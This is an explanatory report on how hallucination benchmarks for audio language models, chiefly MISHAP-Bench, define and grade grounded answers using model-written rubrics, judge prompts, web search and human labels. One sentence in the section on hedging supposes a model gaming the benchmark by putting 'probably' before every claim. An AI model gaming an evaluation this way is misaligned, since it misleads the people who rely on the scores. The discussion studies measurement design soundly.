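Declining to answer counts as grounded because a refusal usually describes the model's own limits, and it is accurate if the model can't make out the sound. It also leaves the user with no false belief about the recording. Zhao and colleagues would dispute this rule, since they see the refusal of an answerable question as a breakdown in the model's use of the evidence. Their objection has some merit, because "I can't tell from this clip" is a claim about the clip, and it may be false if a doorbell is loud and clear. Even so, refusing an easy question is better treated as a separate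 failure.

How often a model declines to answer affects how to read its hallucination rate. Qwen2.5-Omni had the lowest overall hallucination rate of the ten models, at 36.1%, and it declined about three-quarters of the knowledge questions on everyday sounds and speech. Declining is the best response to a question about an unknown microphone, but not to one about the date of the Nagasaki bombing. Soi and colleagues had the judge record whether the model declined, asserted an answer or endorsed the false premise in each reply to a knowledge question, so readers can see how often it declined as well as how often it hallucinated.

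Hedged answers are harder to classify, because the model says something wrong but also warns that it might be wrong. The Arabic competition's two datasets treat them differently. The HalluScore guidelines count a wrong answer given with uncertainty or hesitation as an error, not a hallucination. "Probably on 8 August" would therefore be an error under HalluScore, whereas MISHAP-Bench counts it as hallucinated. The HalluTruthQA guidelines count a whole answer as hallucinated if it contains a single incorrect or unsupported claim, with no exception for hedging. Annotators agreed closely under both sets of guidelines, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.94 for HalluScore and 0.92 for HalluTruthQA. High agreement shows that people can apply a definition consistently, but it can't show which definition is better.

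In the part of the competition that tested detectors on new questions, the development set contained answers from both datasets, but the final test set contained only answers from HalluScore. The winning detector's score fell from 94 to 77, on a scale where 50 is chance. Alansari and colleagues attribute the drop to harder questions, but some of it could come from the change between the two sets in what counts as a hallucination.

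*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* argues for excusing hedged errors. Confident errors are more dangerous because they give the reader no reason to check them. Of 24 researchers surveyed, 23 said that the two kinds of error should be distinguished, but four said that their own work had distinguished them. An audit found that only 35% of recent papers with "hallucination" in the title define it as a confident or plausible error.

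The paper's own labelling procedure doesn't fully separate them either. It puts each question to a model in several wordings and labels the question, not the individual reply. If the model first replies "I don't know" and gets the right answer after a rewording, the question counts as a hallucination under the formal definition. This may be useful for finding out what a model knows, but it would be a poor way to grade a single reply.

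*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a Google Research paper, also defines hallucinations as confident errors. It argues that if every error counts as a hallucination, a model has to choose between withholding useful information and risking a confident mistake. Expressing uncertainty is a third option, if the wording matches how uncertain the model is.

That condition is hard to check, and current models often don't meet it. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of text models, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Excusing every hedged error in that study would have reduced the number of errors counted as hallucinations by about a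 quarter.

A benchmark that excused every hedge would also be easy to game, because a model could put "probably" in front of every claim. Catching this would require comparing a model's hedges with its accuracy over many answers, which a judge that reads one reply at a time can't do. MISHAP-Bench avoids most of the problem by accepting a hedge on its own only where nobody could know the answer. The rule is crude and counts some honestly hedged mistakes as hallucinations, but a judge can apply it to a single reply.

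### How much inference to allow

Graders also have to decide how far an answer can go beyond its evidence. A listener who hears a doorbell might infer that someone is at the door, although the recording contains no direct sign of a person. A strict grader would call this inference unsupported, while a more generous one would accept it as common sense.

A study of text suggests that the definition of a grounded answer can have a very large effect on the measured hallucination rate. For *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), Augnito Research had a language model write clinical notes from 100 transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. A judge graded the notes under two sets of instructions. Under the first, it marked as hallucinated any claim that the transcript didn't state explicitly. Under the second, it also accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and inferences a trained clinician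 would draw. The average hallucination rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. Human annotators put it at 10.4%.

Many of the claims the literal judge rejected were plainly harmless. In one note it rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. It also rejected a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease, which the doctor never named but which fitted the patient's symptoms, his daily ibuprofen and the tests the doctor ordered. The judge rejected an invented family history of colorectal cancer under both sets of instructions.

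Along with the new definition, the second set of instructions came with entries from a medical knowledge base and a step-by-step procedure in which the judge chose "hallucinated" only as a last resort. The study doesn't separate these effects, so allowing inference may not account for the whole drop of 26 percentage points. The judge's rate was close to the human one, but the judge and the annotators may have objected to different claims.

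A judge that allows inference can also accept invented details. The second judge accepted the statement that the patient was "alert, in no acute distress", a standard phrase in clinical notes, although nobody in the conversation made that observation. The judge's instructions allow such phrases if the patient's vital signs are normal, but the transcript doesn't mention any vital signs.

The study sorts claims by their distance from the source, and claims about the doorbell can be sorted the same way. "A chime sounds" is a paraphrase, "someone is at the door" is an inference, and "a courier is at the door" goes beyond what the sound could support. Under the MISHAP-Bench definition, the first claim is clearly acceptable and the third clearly isn't, but the status of the second is unclear. In medicine, a grader can use clinical guidelines to decide what follows from a set of symptoms. Everyday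 sounds have no equivalent, and a doorbell in a sound collection may be an effect recorded with nobody at the door. Whoever writes the grading criteria has to decide how much inference each question allows.

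## How is a reference rubric written for each question?

In MISHAP-Bench, a language model writes a reference rubric for each of the 12,000 questions, describing what would make an answer hallucinated or grounded. Human labels guide the writing of these rubrics, which replace the single stored answer used in the older benchmarks.

Soi and colleagues use rubrics instead of a stored answer because grounded answers can differ in meaning, not only in wording. For example, "There is no cat" and "I can't tell" are both grounded replies to the question about meowing in the doorbell clip. The rubrics cover direct answers, corrections of a false premise and admissions that the evidence is inconclusive.

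*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, reports that judge models agreed well with people overall, with a kappa of about 0.8. But each judge rejected 25–29% of the answers that people had labelled different but valid, compared with about 5% of those labelled correct. Valid alternatives are presumably uncommon in riddles, since most have one expected solution. In MISHAP-Bench, however, most questions contain something false or ask for something unknowable, so corrections and refusals are among the main ways to give a grounded answer.

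### Filling in the template

The procedure has five steps, and the researchers repeat the last four:

1. The language model MiniMax M3 receives a question, the strategy behind it (such as "absent premise") and the clip's audio description. It fills in the template "Hallucinated if <...>. Grounded if <...>."
2. The judge uses these rubrics to label answers that people have already labelled.
3. The researchers read the answers on which the judge and the people disagree. They look for criteria that exclude supported answers or let unsupported claims through.
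4. They revise the rubric formulation, meaning the general way in which M3 writes rubrics.
5. M3 writes the rubrics again, and the researchers measure the judge's agreement with people again.

Because the revisions are general, lessons from 1,000 labelled answers can apply to all 12,000 questions. However, the procedure has no step for repairing an individual faulty rubric.

M3 writes each rubric without seeing any answers to the question, so one model's answer can't shape the criteria for the others. The rubric therefore has to cover replies that models might give. Having the strategy makes this easier for M3, since it indicates what kind of mistake the question is likely to cause.

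### The piano and the violin

Soi and colleagues illustrate the revision step with a clip described as solo piano and a question about which violin technique the player uses. A rubric that requires the reply to correct the question's premise would wrongly fail "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip." If a human annotator had labelled that reply grounded, the researchers would broaden the rubric to accept it.

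The paper describes this change without printing either rubric. In its template, the two versions might look like this:

**Before:** The answer is hallucinated if it names or describes a violin technique, or treats a violin as present. It is grounded if it says that the clip has no violin and contains only a piano.

Under the revised rubric, an answer is hallucinated if it names or describes a violin technique, or treats a violin as present. It is grounded if it states that there is no violin, or that a violin technique cannot be identified from the clip.

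| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "The violinist is playing pizzicato." | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "There is no violin here, only a piano." | Grounded | Grounded |
| "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip." | Meets neither clause; the judge fails it | Grounded |
| "I can't name the technique, but the violin is clearly bowed." | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "It's a slow, gentle piece." | Meets neither clause | Meets neither clause |

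The reply in the third row contains nothing invented, so it doesn't meet the first clause of the old rubric. It fails only if the judge treats an answer that doesn't meet the "grounded" clause as hallucinated. Broadening that clause fixes the problem for this reply but not for the one in the last row, which doesn't address the violin at all. The judge needs a general rule for such cases. For knowledge questions, the rule in the judge prompt is that everything that isn't invented counts as grounded.

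A rubric can also become too broad. If the new second clause accepted any expression of uncertainty, the reply about the bowed violin might pass because it opens by expressing uncertainty. The first clause must still apply, and Soi and colleagues say that the revised rubric should keep its restriction against invented violin details.

Passing the reply in the third row seems right, because the definition depends on what an answer presents as fact and the reply doesn't say that there is a violin. It could still leave a user believing that there is one.

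### Three versions of the rubric

Soi and colleagues tested three formulations of the rubric against human labels and used the third for the full benchmark.

| Rubric formulation | Cohen's kappa | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.722 | 86.4% |
| Version 2 | 0.781 | 89.3% |
| Version 3 | 0.797 | 90.1% |

They conclude that the judge isn't overly sensitive to wording, since agreement is high in all three versions. That fairly describes the overall rate, but the difference looks larger when counted in disagreements. On 1,000 answers, version 1 would leave 136 disagreements and version 3 would leave 99, about a quarter fewer. Agreement also varied more across these versions than across three versions of the judge prompt. This fits their finding that adding a rubric improved agreement more than any other component did.

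Most of the gain in agreement came between versions 1 and 2. Version 3 agreed with the human labels on only about eight more answers in 1,000 than version 2, which could easily be chance. The researchers also revised the rubrics by studying disagreements on the labelled answers, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones. Since the same team wrote all three versions, the results don't measure how far agreement would fall if another team wrote the rubrics from scratch. The paper doesn't include the text of the three versions, so readers can't see which change mattered.

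Collecting human labels is the expensive part of this procedure, and a cheaper version would use disagreement among several judge models to find the unclear criteria. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this idea with five judge models from three companies. They split existing rubrics into clauses, found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them without using human labels.

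On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed with one another more. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for more than two raters, rose by 0.069. Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen clauses produced no such gain, so choosing the contested clauses helped. But the judges' agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change. On two other datasets, of medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to count as an effect under the rules Han and Kim had set in advance.

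For example, five judges could all read the old piano rubric the same way and fail "I cannot identify a violin technique", leaving no disagreement to investigate. Only a person's label would reveal the problem. However, Han and Kim didn't test revision guided by human labels, so their results don't show that it would have worked better.

### When people write the rubrics

A model may also write worse criteria than a person would. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had judge models choose the better of two responses to an instruction. The judges matched human preferences about 27 percentage points more often with rubrics written by people than with rubrics written by models. The models were good at checking explicit instructions but often missed unstated requirements. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks even if the instruction doesn't mention them.

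The gap is probably smaller for MISHAP-Bench. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs for their difficulty, and their models had to infer what a good response requires from the instruction alone. The task is easier for M3 because it is given the question's strategy and a description of the clip. M3 can still miss an unusual but acceptable way of replying, as in the piano example.

People wrote all the criteria for *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests how well voice assistants follow a conversation. Hallucination is only one of the ways to fail it. Contributors recorded themselves talking to one of two audio models until it made a mistake. They then wrote yes-or-no criteria for the reply the model should have given, and three groups of reviewers checked the work. The 452 conversations have 1,712 criteria, or about four each.

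In one conversation, the user mentions buying "one of these cool things" from a drugstore while something vibrates in the background, and later asks how to use it. To meet the criterion, the reply must identify the item as a vibrating device, such as an electric toothbrush or razor. The contributor knew what the sound was and named it in the criterion, so a text-only judge can grade the reply without hearing the clip or reading a description of it.

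The criteria are meant to be atomic, each testing a single requirement, but some test several. For example, one criterion for a conversation about a holiday booking requires the reply to give the check-in date as Friday 14 November at the Emerald Bay resort. GPT-4o Audio Preview gave the right date and resort but no weekday, and the reply is marked as a pass in the published example. A stricter grader could have failed it. Separate criteria for the weekday, date and resort would have avoided this ambiguity.

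Yes-or-no criteria seem easier to apply consistently than graded ones. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, agreement between judge models and people was about 20 points higher when each criterion had two possible grades instead of three. Some of that gain is automatic, because raters have fewer ways to disagree when there are fewer grades.

Gosai and colleagues had people grade sampled replies against all 1,712 criteria, then measured how closely six judge models agreed with the human grades. Kappa ranged from 0.765 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.873 for o4-mini. Models tend to favour their own output, so the researchers didn't use any of the models under test as judges, even those that could have graded text. Judges could still favour models from their own family. The graded replies came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview, and OpenAI also made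 the three judges with the highest agreement.

These figures are for single criteria, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.797 from Soi and colleagues, which is for verdicts on whole answers. A model passes a conversation in Audio MultiChallenge only if it meets every criterion. The chosen judge agrees with people on about 93% of criteria. If its errors were independent, it would disagree with people on at least one criterion in roughly a quarter of conversations, although not every disagreement would change whether the model passes.

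A list of criteria also covers only what its writer thought of, so a reply that identifies the toothbrush and adds an invented brand name would still pass. Gosai and colleagues include some criteria for what a reply must leave out, such as "Avoids mentioning leather products", but nobody can list in advance every detail a model might invent. The MISHAP-Bench template instead rules out a whole category, such as any detail about a violin, and leaves other unsupported claims to the judge prompt. The judge then has more to decide without a specific criterion, which probably makes its grades less consistent.

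### When a model writes the rubrics

*OmniVChat* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write atomic criteria. Its benchmark has 2,800 mostly short conversations in which a user speaks to a camera, all in software-generated videos. One model captions each finished clip. Another uses the caption to write a reference reply and a rubric, then checks that every criterion is a yes-or-no question and that the reference reply meets all of them.

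The criteria are arranged in tiers. For a question about the pattern on a mug, the reply must first be in English (tier 0), then identify a reindeer (tier 1), then say that the pattern is red and that it is a silhouette (tier 2), and finally have a relaxed tone (tier 3). A reply earns points in a tier only if it has met every criterion in the earlier ones.

Six judge models used these rubrics to grade the same replies from Gemini 3.7 Flash. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 87.8–96.5% of the criteria (kappa 0.532–0.845). They gave whole replies the same score less often, in 65.8–88.7% of cases. The tiers are part of the reason, because judges who disagree about the reindeer also disagree about whether the colour can earn a point.

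He et al. didn't compare the judges with human graders, so their kappas measure only how similarly different models apply a criterion. Han and Kim's results are a reason not to treat agreement between models as evidence that people would apply the criterion the same way.

Some rubrics have the same requirement as the old piano rubric. In one conversation, a user holds up a bright yellow sweater, calls it navy blue and asks how to wash it. The only tier 1 criterion is that the reply corrects the colour. A reply that gives good advice on washing wool without mentioning the colour would score zero, even though nothing in it is made up. That may be reasonable for a benchmark of helpful conversation, but a low score in the "anti-hallucination" category doesn't necessarily indicate a high hallucination rate.

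| | Rubric writer | What the writer works from | Form | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soi and colleagues | MiniMax M3, guided by human labels | Question, strategy and audio description | One text with two clauses | 0.797 with people (final version) |
| Gosai and colleagues | The people who recorded the conversations | The conversation and the model's mistake | About four yes-or-no criteria | 0.765–0.873 with people |
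| He and colleagues | A language model | A caption of the clip and answers to follow-up questions | Yes-or-no criteria in tiers | 0.532–0.845 between judges |

### When the description is wrong

A rubric written from a description of the audio can be no more accurate than the description. Suppose a dog barks faintly behind a doorbell, but the description mentions only the doorbell. A question about how many times the dog barks would then look like an absent-premise question. M3 would write a rubric that counts any answer reporting barking as hallucinated, and the judge, reading the same description, would not catch the error. It would fail a model that correctly reported the barking and pass one that said there was no dog.

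The model that writes the questions might notice the dog, because it receives the clip as well as the description. The researchers also discarded clips with vague descriptions, but "a doorbell rings twice" is specific enough to pass that check. Human annotators can hear the dog too, so their labels would differ from the judge's. But revising the general formulation wouldn't help, because M3 would write the new rubric from the same description, so someone would have to correct the description first.

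He and colleagues did this for a smaller set of 360 videos recorded on phones. They collected three captions for each video, merged them, and had a person correct the result against the recording before a model wrote the rubric. In 62 of the 360 videos (17%), one of the captions had left out what the user said. The rate for MISHAP-Bench could be very different, because its descriptions come from existing datasets and its speech clips come with transcripts. Soi and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may miss audible details but don't estimate how often.

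For the generated videos, He and colleagues used a less demanding check. The model that writes the rubric can query the model that processed the clip for missing details. In one video, a man asks whether the meeting room on his left is open, and the caption didn't make this clear. The rubric relies on the follow-up answer, that the door on his left was closed. Because the two models can make the same mistake, people also inspected every clip.

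Rubrics for knowledge questions can also contain factual errors. M3 is given only the question, the strategy and the description, so any date it writes for the Nagasaki bombing comes from its training. The judge is instructed to take facts from the rubric, so if M3 wrote 8 August, the judge could fail a model that correctly said 9 August, unless a web search exposed the mistake. Soi and colleagues say they verified the generated data before using it, but they don't report how many rubrics contained errors.

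## How do human labels shape the judge's instructions?

Each rubric describes hallucinated and grounded answers to one question. The judge prompt contains general instructions for applying any rubric to a whole reply. Soi and colleagues used human labels to revise these instructions, much as they did with the rubrics, and included some of the labelled answers in the prompt as examples.

### What the judge receives

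The judge in MISHAP-Bench is the language model Qwen3.8-27B. For each reply, it receives the question, the reply, the clip's audio description and the rubric. Context and knowledge questions have separate prompts because they depend on different evidence. Both prompts state a decision criterion, give six worked examples and then present the case to be judged. Only the knowledge prompt lets the judge search the web.

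The knowledge prompt begins by limiting the judge to deciding "whether a model's answer invented world knowledge", not whether the answer was useful or complete. The judge is told that it can't hear the clip and that every question contains one of four kinds of bait, the four knowledge strategies. One of the verdict rules that follow, which matters for longer replies, is to judge a reply by its final position. A model that gives a date and then retracts it hasn't asserted the date, but putting "approximately" before a figure doesn't count as a retraction.

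The judge can't reply in prose. It can either search or submit a verdict, and a submission on a knowledge question has up to three parts:

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Grounded; hallucinated |
| Stance | Abstained; asserted; endorsed false premise |
| Evidence (only after a search) | Confirms; refutes; insufficient |

"Asserted" means the reply gives specific facts as its answer, right or wrong. "Endorsed false premise" means the reply builds on the false claim in the question or reports the contents of a source nobody can verify.

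### From search to verdict

Suppose a speaker in a clip mentions Hiroshima. The question asks when the next atomic strike took place and which aircraft carried the bomb, and the model replies, "It was on 8 August 1945, and the aircraft was Bockscar."

The reply contains a specific date and name, so the judge has to search. It can make up to three searches, each a short string of keywords. Under its instructions, the judge should include the term or figure that the model gave and should not copy the question, because conversational wording makes a poor query. The judge might start with "Nagasaki atomic bomb aircraft Bockscar" and find pages that confirm the name.

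The judge shouldn't stop there, because the questions usually ask for two details and it has to run a second search to check the other one. It searches for "Nagasaki atomic bombing 8 August 1945" and finds that the bombing took place on 9 August. One wrong detail is enough to fail the reply, so the judge submits "hallucinated", with the stance "asserted" and the evidence label "refutes". If it had checked only the aircraft, it would have passed the reply.

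Other replies to the same question would take different routes:

| Reply | Search | Stance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On 9 August 1945, and the aircraft was Bockscar." | Confirms both details | Asserted | Grounded |
| "I don't know the date or the aircraft." | None, as there is nothing to check | Abstained | Grounded |
| "8 August 1945. Actually, I'm not sure of that, so I can't give you a date." | None, as the model has withdrawn the date | Abstained | Grounded |

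The judge also skips the search when a reply names the person who recorded a clip or describes the contents of an invented book, because no web page could support either claim.

Searching works less well for obscure facts. If the results don't address the claim, the judge goes back to the verdict rules, which treat anything that isn't invented as grounded. The judge should fail a name or figure that "nothing could support", but three keyword searches can't establish that no support exists. A plausible made-up name for a minor drum stroke might pass because few people have written about the subject.

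The judge should also label a reply hallucinated if it is sure from its own knowledge that the reply is wrong, even when the search results are inconclusive. This lets it catch some errors that a search would miss, but it also means that the label can depend on what a 27-billion-parameter model remembers about a question the team chose for its obscurity.

### Two uses of the human labels

To revise the rules, Soi and colleagues read the cases where the judge and the annotators disagreed, looking for unclear or missing instructions.

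The paper doesn't trace individual rules to specific disagreements, but several seem to have been added to correct the judge's mistakes. One is "A hedge is not a withdrawal", a distinction few people would think to write down before seeing a judge miss it. Another is that ignoring a false claim doesn't count as endorsing it.

The human-labelled answers also supply the worked examples in the judge's prompts. Each prompt has a fixed set of six real cases, three grounded and three hallucinated. Each case shows the same four inputs the judge gets for a new reply, followed by the human verdict. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training.

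The examples contain only the verdict, with no explanation of why an answer failed, so the judge has to work that out from the rubric and the reply. They also show no searches, so the judge can't learn from them when to look something up.

The annotators didn't assign a stance, so the figures for how often each model declined or accepted a false premise depend on the judge alone. The agreement figures cover only the grounded and hallucinated labels.

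In the knowledge prompt, the team also tells the judge that the annotator reached each verdict "after reading exactly what you are reading". That isn't quite true, since the annotators could also play the clip. If an annotator had passed a reply that mentioned a dog because it was audible in the clip, but the description left it out, the example would show a verdict that nobody could have reached from the text. With only six examples to pick, the team could easily have avoided such cases, but the paper doesn't explain how they chose them.

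### Which parts raised agreement

Soi and colleagues tested the judge's components by adding them one at a time and measuring agreement with the human labels after each step.

| Setup | Effect on agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Initial prompt | Starting point |
| Rubric added | Largest gain |
| Six human-labelled examples added | Further gain |
| Web search added | Little change |
| Refined prompt substituted | Another clear gain |

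The components were added one at a time, so the measured effect of each depends on those added before it. The rubric was added first, when agreement had the most room to improve. The annotators also had a rubric, so giving one to the judge was likely to bring its judgments closer to theirs.

Research on text supports the idea that a judge mainly needs to know what counts as a hallucination. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, marking an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the stored answer or made a false claim. Seven judge models then labelled the same answers. Under their first, stricter instruction, anything the short stored answer didn't support counted as a hallucination, so a correct answer with a true extra detail would fail.

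When the researchers gave the judges the annotators' criterion instead, agreement rose for most judges. For GPT-5-mini, kappa rose from 0.53 to 0.76 on answers from Llama-3-8B and from 0.19 to 0.63 on answers from Mistral-7B. A longer version with more explicit decision steps did not consistently improve agreement. When the researchers varied the criterion and the amount of structure separately for GPT-5-mini, only the criterion made a detectable difference.

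A more capable judge doesn't necessarily infer the right criterion. Under the first instruction, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of the 300 Mistral-7B answers and had a kappa of 0.02, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.69. Changing the criterion didn't help every judge. Llama-3-8B agreed less with human annotators on two of the three sets of answers because it missed many more hallucinations.

The stricter criterion lowered agreement in this study because the annotators used a different one. It isn't wrong in itself, and MISHAP-Bench uses a similar one for context questions.

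The small effect of web search in MISHAP-Bench is harder to interpret. Search is available only for knowledge questions. If these questions made up half of the test answers, as they do in the full benchmark, a gain of four points on them would be a gain of only two points overall. Many replies also contain nothing to look up, particularly those from models that often decline to answer.

The annotators may also not have looked up the facts themselves. Soi and colleagues don't say whether the annotators consulted anything beyond what their tool displayed. If an annotator accepted a wrong date and the judge rejected it after a search, the search would have made the verdict more accurate but lowered agreement. The test therefore shows that search barely changed how often the judge agreed with people, but it doesn't show whether search made the judge's facts more reliable.

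The team also compared three versions of the judge prompt:

| Version | Cohen's kappa | Agreement rate | Disagreements per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.741 | 87.3% | 127 |
| 2 | 0.749 | 87.6% | 124 |
| 3 | 0.797 | 90.1% | 99 |

The first revision made almost no difference, and the second removed about a fifth of the remaining disagreements. Soi and colleagues print only the final version, so readers can't see what changed between the second and the third. As with the rubrics, some of the gain may not carry over to new answers.

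### Showing the judge annotated answers to the same task

The six examples in MISHAP-Bench come from other questions, so they can show the judge how to apply a rubric but not what a mistake about the current clip would look like. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025) uses more closely matched examples. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from documents supplied to it.) Its judge, FaithJudge, checks whether a summary of an article contains claims the article doesn't support. The judge's prompt first gives other models' summaries of the same article, in which people have marked the hallucinated passages and labelled how serious they are.

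The researchers tested it on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten annotated summaries each. For each summary, the judge was given the annotations for the other nine. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that the judge catches and the share of clean ones that it passes. The figures without examples come from a standard prompt that also requires a verdict on the whole summary.

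| Judge model | Without annotated examples | With annotated examples |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

Five of the six models improved by more than ten points. Llama-3.1 8B didn't improve, but the similarly sized Qwen-2.5 7B gained 19 points, so small models evidently differ in how well they use examples.

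With o3-mini-high, FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries that people had labelled as containing an unwanted hallucination (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 clean ones (87%). It had more misses than false alarms, and Tamber and colleagues note that it tends to underpredict hallucinations. As the number of examples rose, the judge caught noticeably more hallucinations but passed slightly fewer clean summaries.

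The 84% excludes the difficult cases, about a fifth of the summaries, which contained only additions that people considered harmless or couldn't agree how to classify. Harmless additions were typically details that were missing from the article but supported by general knowledge. FaithJudge flagged 34 of these 84 summaries and passed the rest. These additions resemble the inference that someone is at the door when a doorbell rings, which the MISHAP-Bench definition also leaves unclear.

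Annotated examples helped less when Tamber and colleagues moved from summaries to answering questions from supplied passages, raising balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4%. Question answering is closer than summarization to what audio models do.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle private information, reports a similar result on a small sample. The researchers gave judge models human annotations of other responses to the same prompt. As the judges saw more of these annotations, their verdicts on 60 responses came closer to the researchers' own careful labels.

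The drawback of this method is the amount of annotation it requires. FaithJudge needs several annotated answers for every article, and the equivalent for MISHAP-Bench would be several for each of its 12,000 questions. Soi and colleagues labelled 1,000 answers, so most of the questions have none. A rubric provides some of the same guidance with much less work, but it can cover only mistakes that its writers anticipate, while an annotated answer contains one that a model made.

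### Choosing the examples

The examples in a judge's prompt can also bias its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) used a small judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. The study kept the answers fixed and changed the four examples in the judge's prompt. People accepted 56.5% of 200 answers from one benchmark. The judge accepted about 55% when its prompt had two accepted and two rejected examples, but 86% when it had three accepted and one rejected.

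The opposite imbalance had little effect. With one accepted and three rejected examples, the judge accepted 58%. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so examples of acceptance strengthen that tendency, while examples of rejection must first counteract it. The same pattern appeared on a second benchmark, with a smaller jump. The study used only one set of examples for each imbalance, and the set with three accepted examples also had a different mix of question types, which may account for part of the effect.

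The agreement rate wouldn't have revealed the problem. The judge disagreed with people on 73 of the 200 answers when most of its examples were accepted answers, compared with 82 and 69 for the two balanced sets. But with the unbalanced set, the errors no longer cancelled out. The judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected only seven, so its acceptance rate was almost 30 points too high. This kind of error would be particularly damaging for MISHAP-Bench, which reports a rate for each model. Using three examples of each verdict is an easy precaution.

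The choice of examples still matters when the set is balanced. The two balanced sets differed by 13 disagreements on the first benchmark and by 15 on the second. The judge in this study was weak, with a kappa well below the annotators', and a larger model may be less sensitive to the choice. Soi and colleagues report results for only one set of six, so it isn't clear how much their 90.1% would change with another.

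Six examples are probably enough, however. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which presents a method for deciding whether a judge model can stand in for human annotators, includes an experiment with zero to fifteen examples on five datasets. Results usually changed little beyond three to five examples. The main exceptions were one dataset where the number of examples mattered more, and two Gemini models that kept improving up to fifteen examples on another dataset.

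### Sensible instructions that don't help

In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) used human grades to choose a judge for replies about spoken passages. The judge had to decide whether a reply meant the same as the stored answer, so it scored correctness rather than groundedness. The team graded 93 replies by hand and compared seven candidate judges with these grades. Gemma-4-12B agreed with them most often, on 89 replies, but the team chose Qwen3-8B, which agreed on 88 and took about two-thirds as long. Qwen3.6-27B, more than three times the size of Qwen3-8B, also agreed on 88.

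The team then tried three improvements:

| Change | Agreement with hand grades |
|---|---|
| Telling the judge not to reward long answers | Fell from 92% to 89% |
| Removing the transcript from the judge's input | Fell from 94% to 90% |
| Having the judge reason step by step | No improvement |

Nesterenko and colleagues report that the instruction about long answers had the opposite of its intended effect. The judge started treating length as evidence that an answer was correct, instead of checking the fact. Mentioning the bias may have caused the judge to use a feature that had previously had little effect on its grades.

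The transcript was removed because the judge's instructions never referred to it and the stored answer seemed sufficient. A plausible explanation for the drop is that the transcript helps the judge tell whether two differently worded answers refer to the same thing. This is also a reason to give the MISHAP-Bench judge the audio description for knowledge questions, even though the description can't be used to verify any fact about the world.

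Step-by-step reasoning took roughly ten times as long, and the program could not find a readable verdict in nearly a fifth of the responses, so part of the problem was the output format. With a step-by-step rubric, Qwen3-8B agreed on 82 of the 93 replies, six fewer than without one. This result may not apply to newer or larger judges. *AltRA-Test* compared levels of reasoning effort in three Gemini models and found that higher effort generally, though not always, made them better judges.

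Each of the 93 replies is worth about one percentage point. The drop from 92% to 89% is about three replies, and the drop from 94% to 90% is about four, so either could be due to chance. For an agreement rate of 88 out of 93, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 98%. The experiment is better evidence that these changes don't greatly improve agreement than that they reduce it.

More detailed instructions have had mixed results elsewhere too. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of long answers to medical questions, gave GPT-4o either coarse or fine-grained annotation instructions and compared its ratings with those of experts. The fine-grained instructions helped when it rated correctness on a three-point scale, but the coarse ones worked better for relevance. Soi and colleagues tested the long list of detailed rules in the MISHAP-Bench knowledge prompt only together, so some of the rules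 may contribute nothing.

Nesterenko and colleagues also traced some of the judge's disagreements with the hand grades to two faulty reference entries. In one case, the recording named two properties but the stored answer listed only one, so every reply that gave both was marked wrong. In the other, a reply that matched the stored answer word for word had the wrong label. Correcting the two entries raised agreement from 87 to 88 of the 93. If the team had assumed the judge was wrong and rewritten its instructions to match, they would have made the prompt worse.

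## How closely do judges agree with people, and how sound are the tests?

Since agreement with people is the main evidence that a judge works, the human labels need as much scrutiny as the judge. The finished MISHAP-Bench judge agrees well with the annotators, giving the same label on 90.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.797. Some features of the test probably make the judge look a little better than it is.

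### Seven annotators and 1,000 answers

Soi and colleagues recruited seven multilingual graduate researchers, four doctoral and three master's, to label 1,000 answers sampled from the models under test. The annotators worked independently under a common protocol. They compared each claim in an answer with the relevant evidence, then labelled the whole answer grounded or hallucinated.

Because each answer gets a single label, an annotator and the judge can agree on the label for different reasons. If an answer about the doorbell mentions both a courier and a brass bell, the annotator might object to the courier and the judge to the brass. Both would label the answer hallucinated, and the test would count this as agreement. Agreement about which claims are unsupported could therefore be lower than 90.1%, but the labels can't show by how much.

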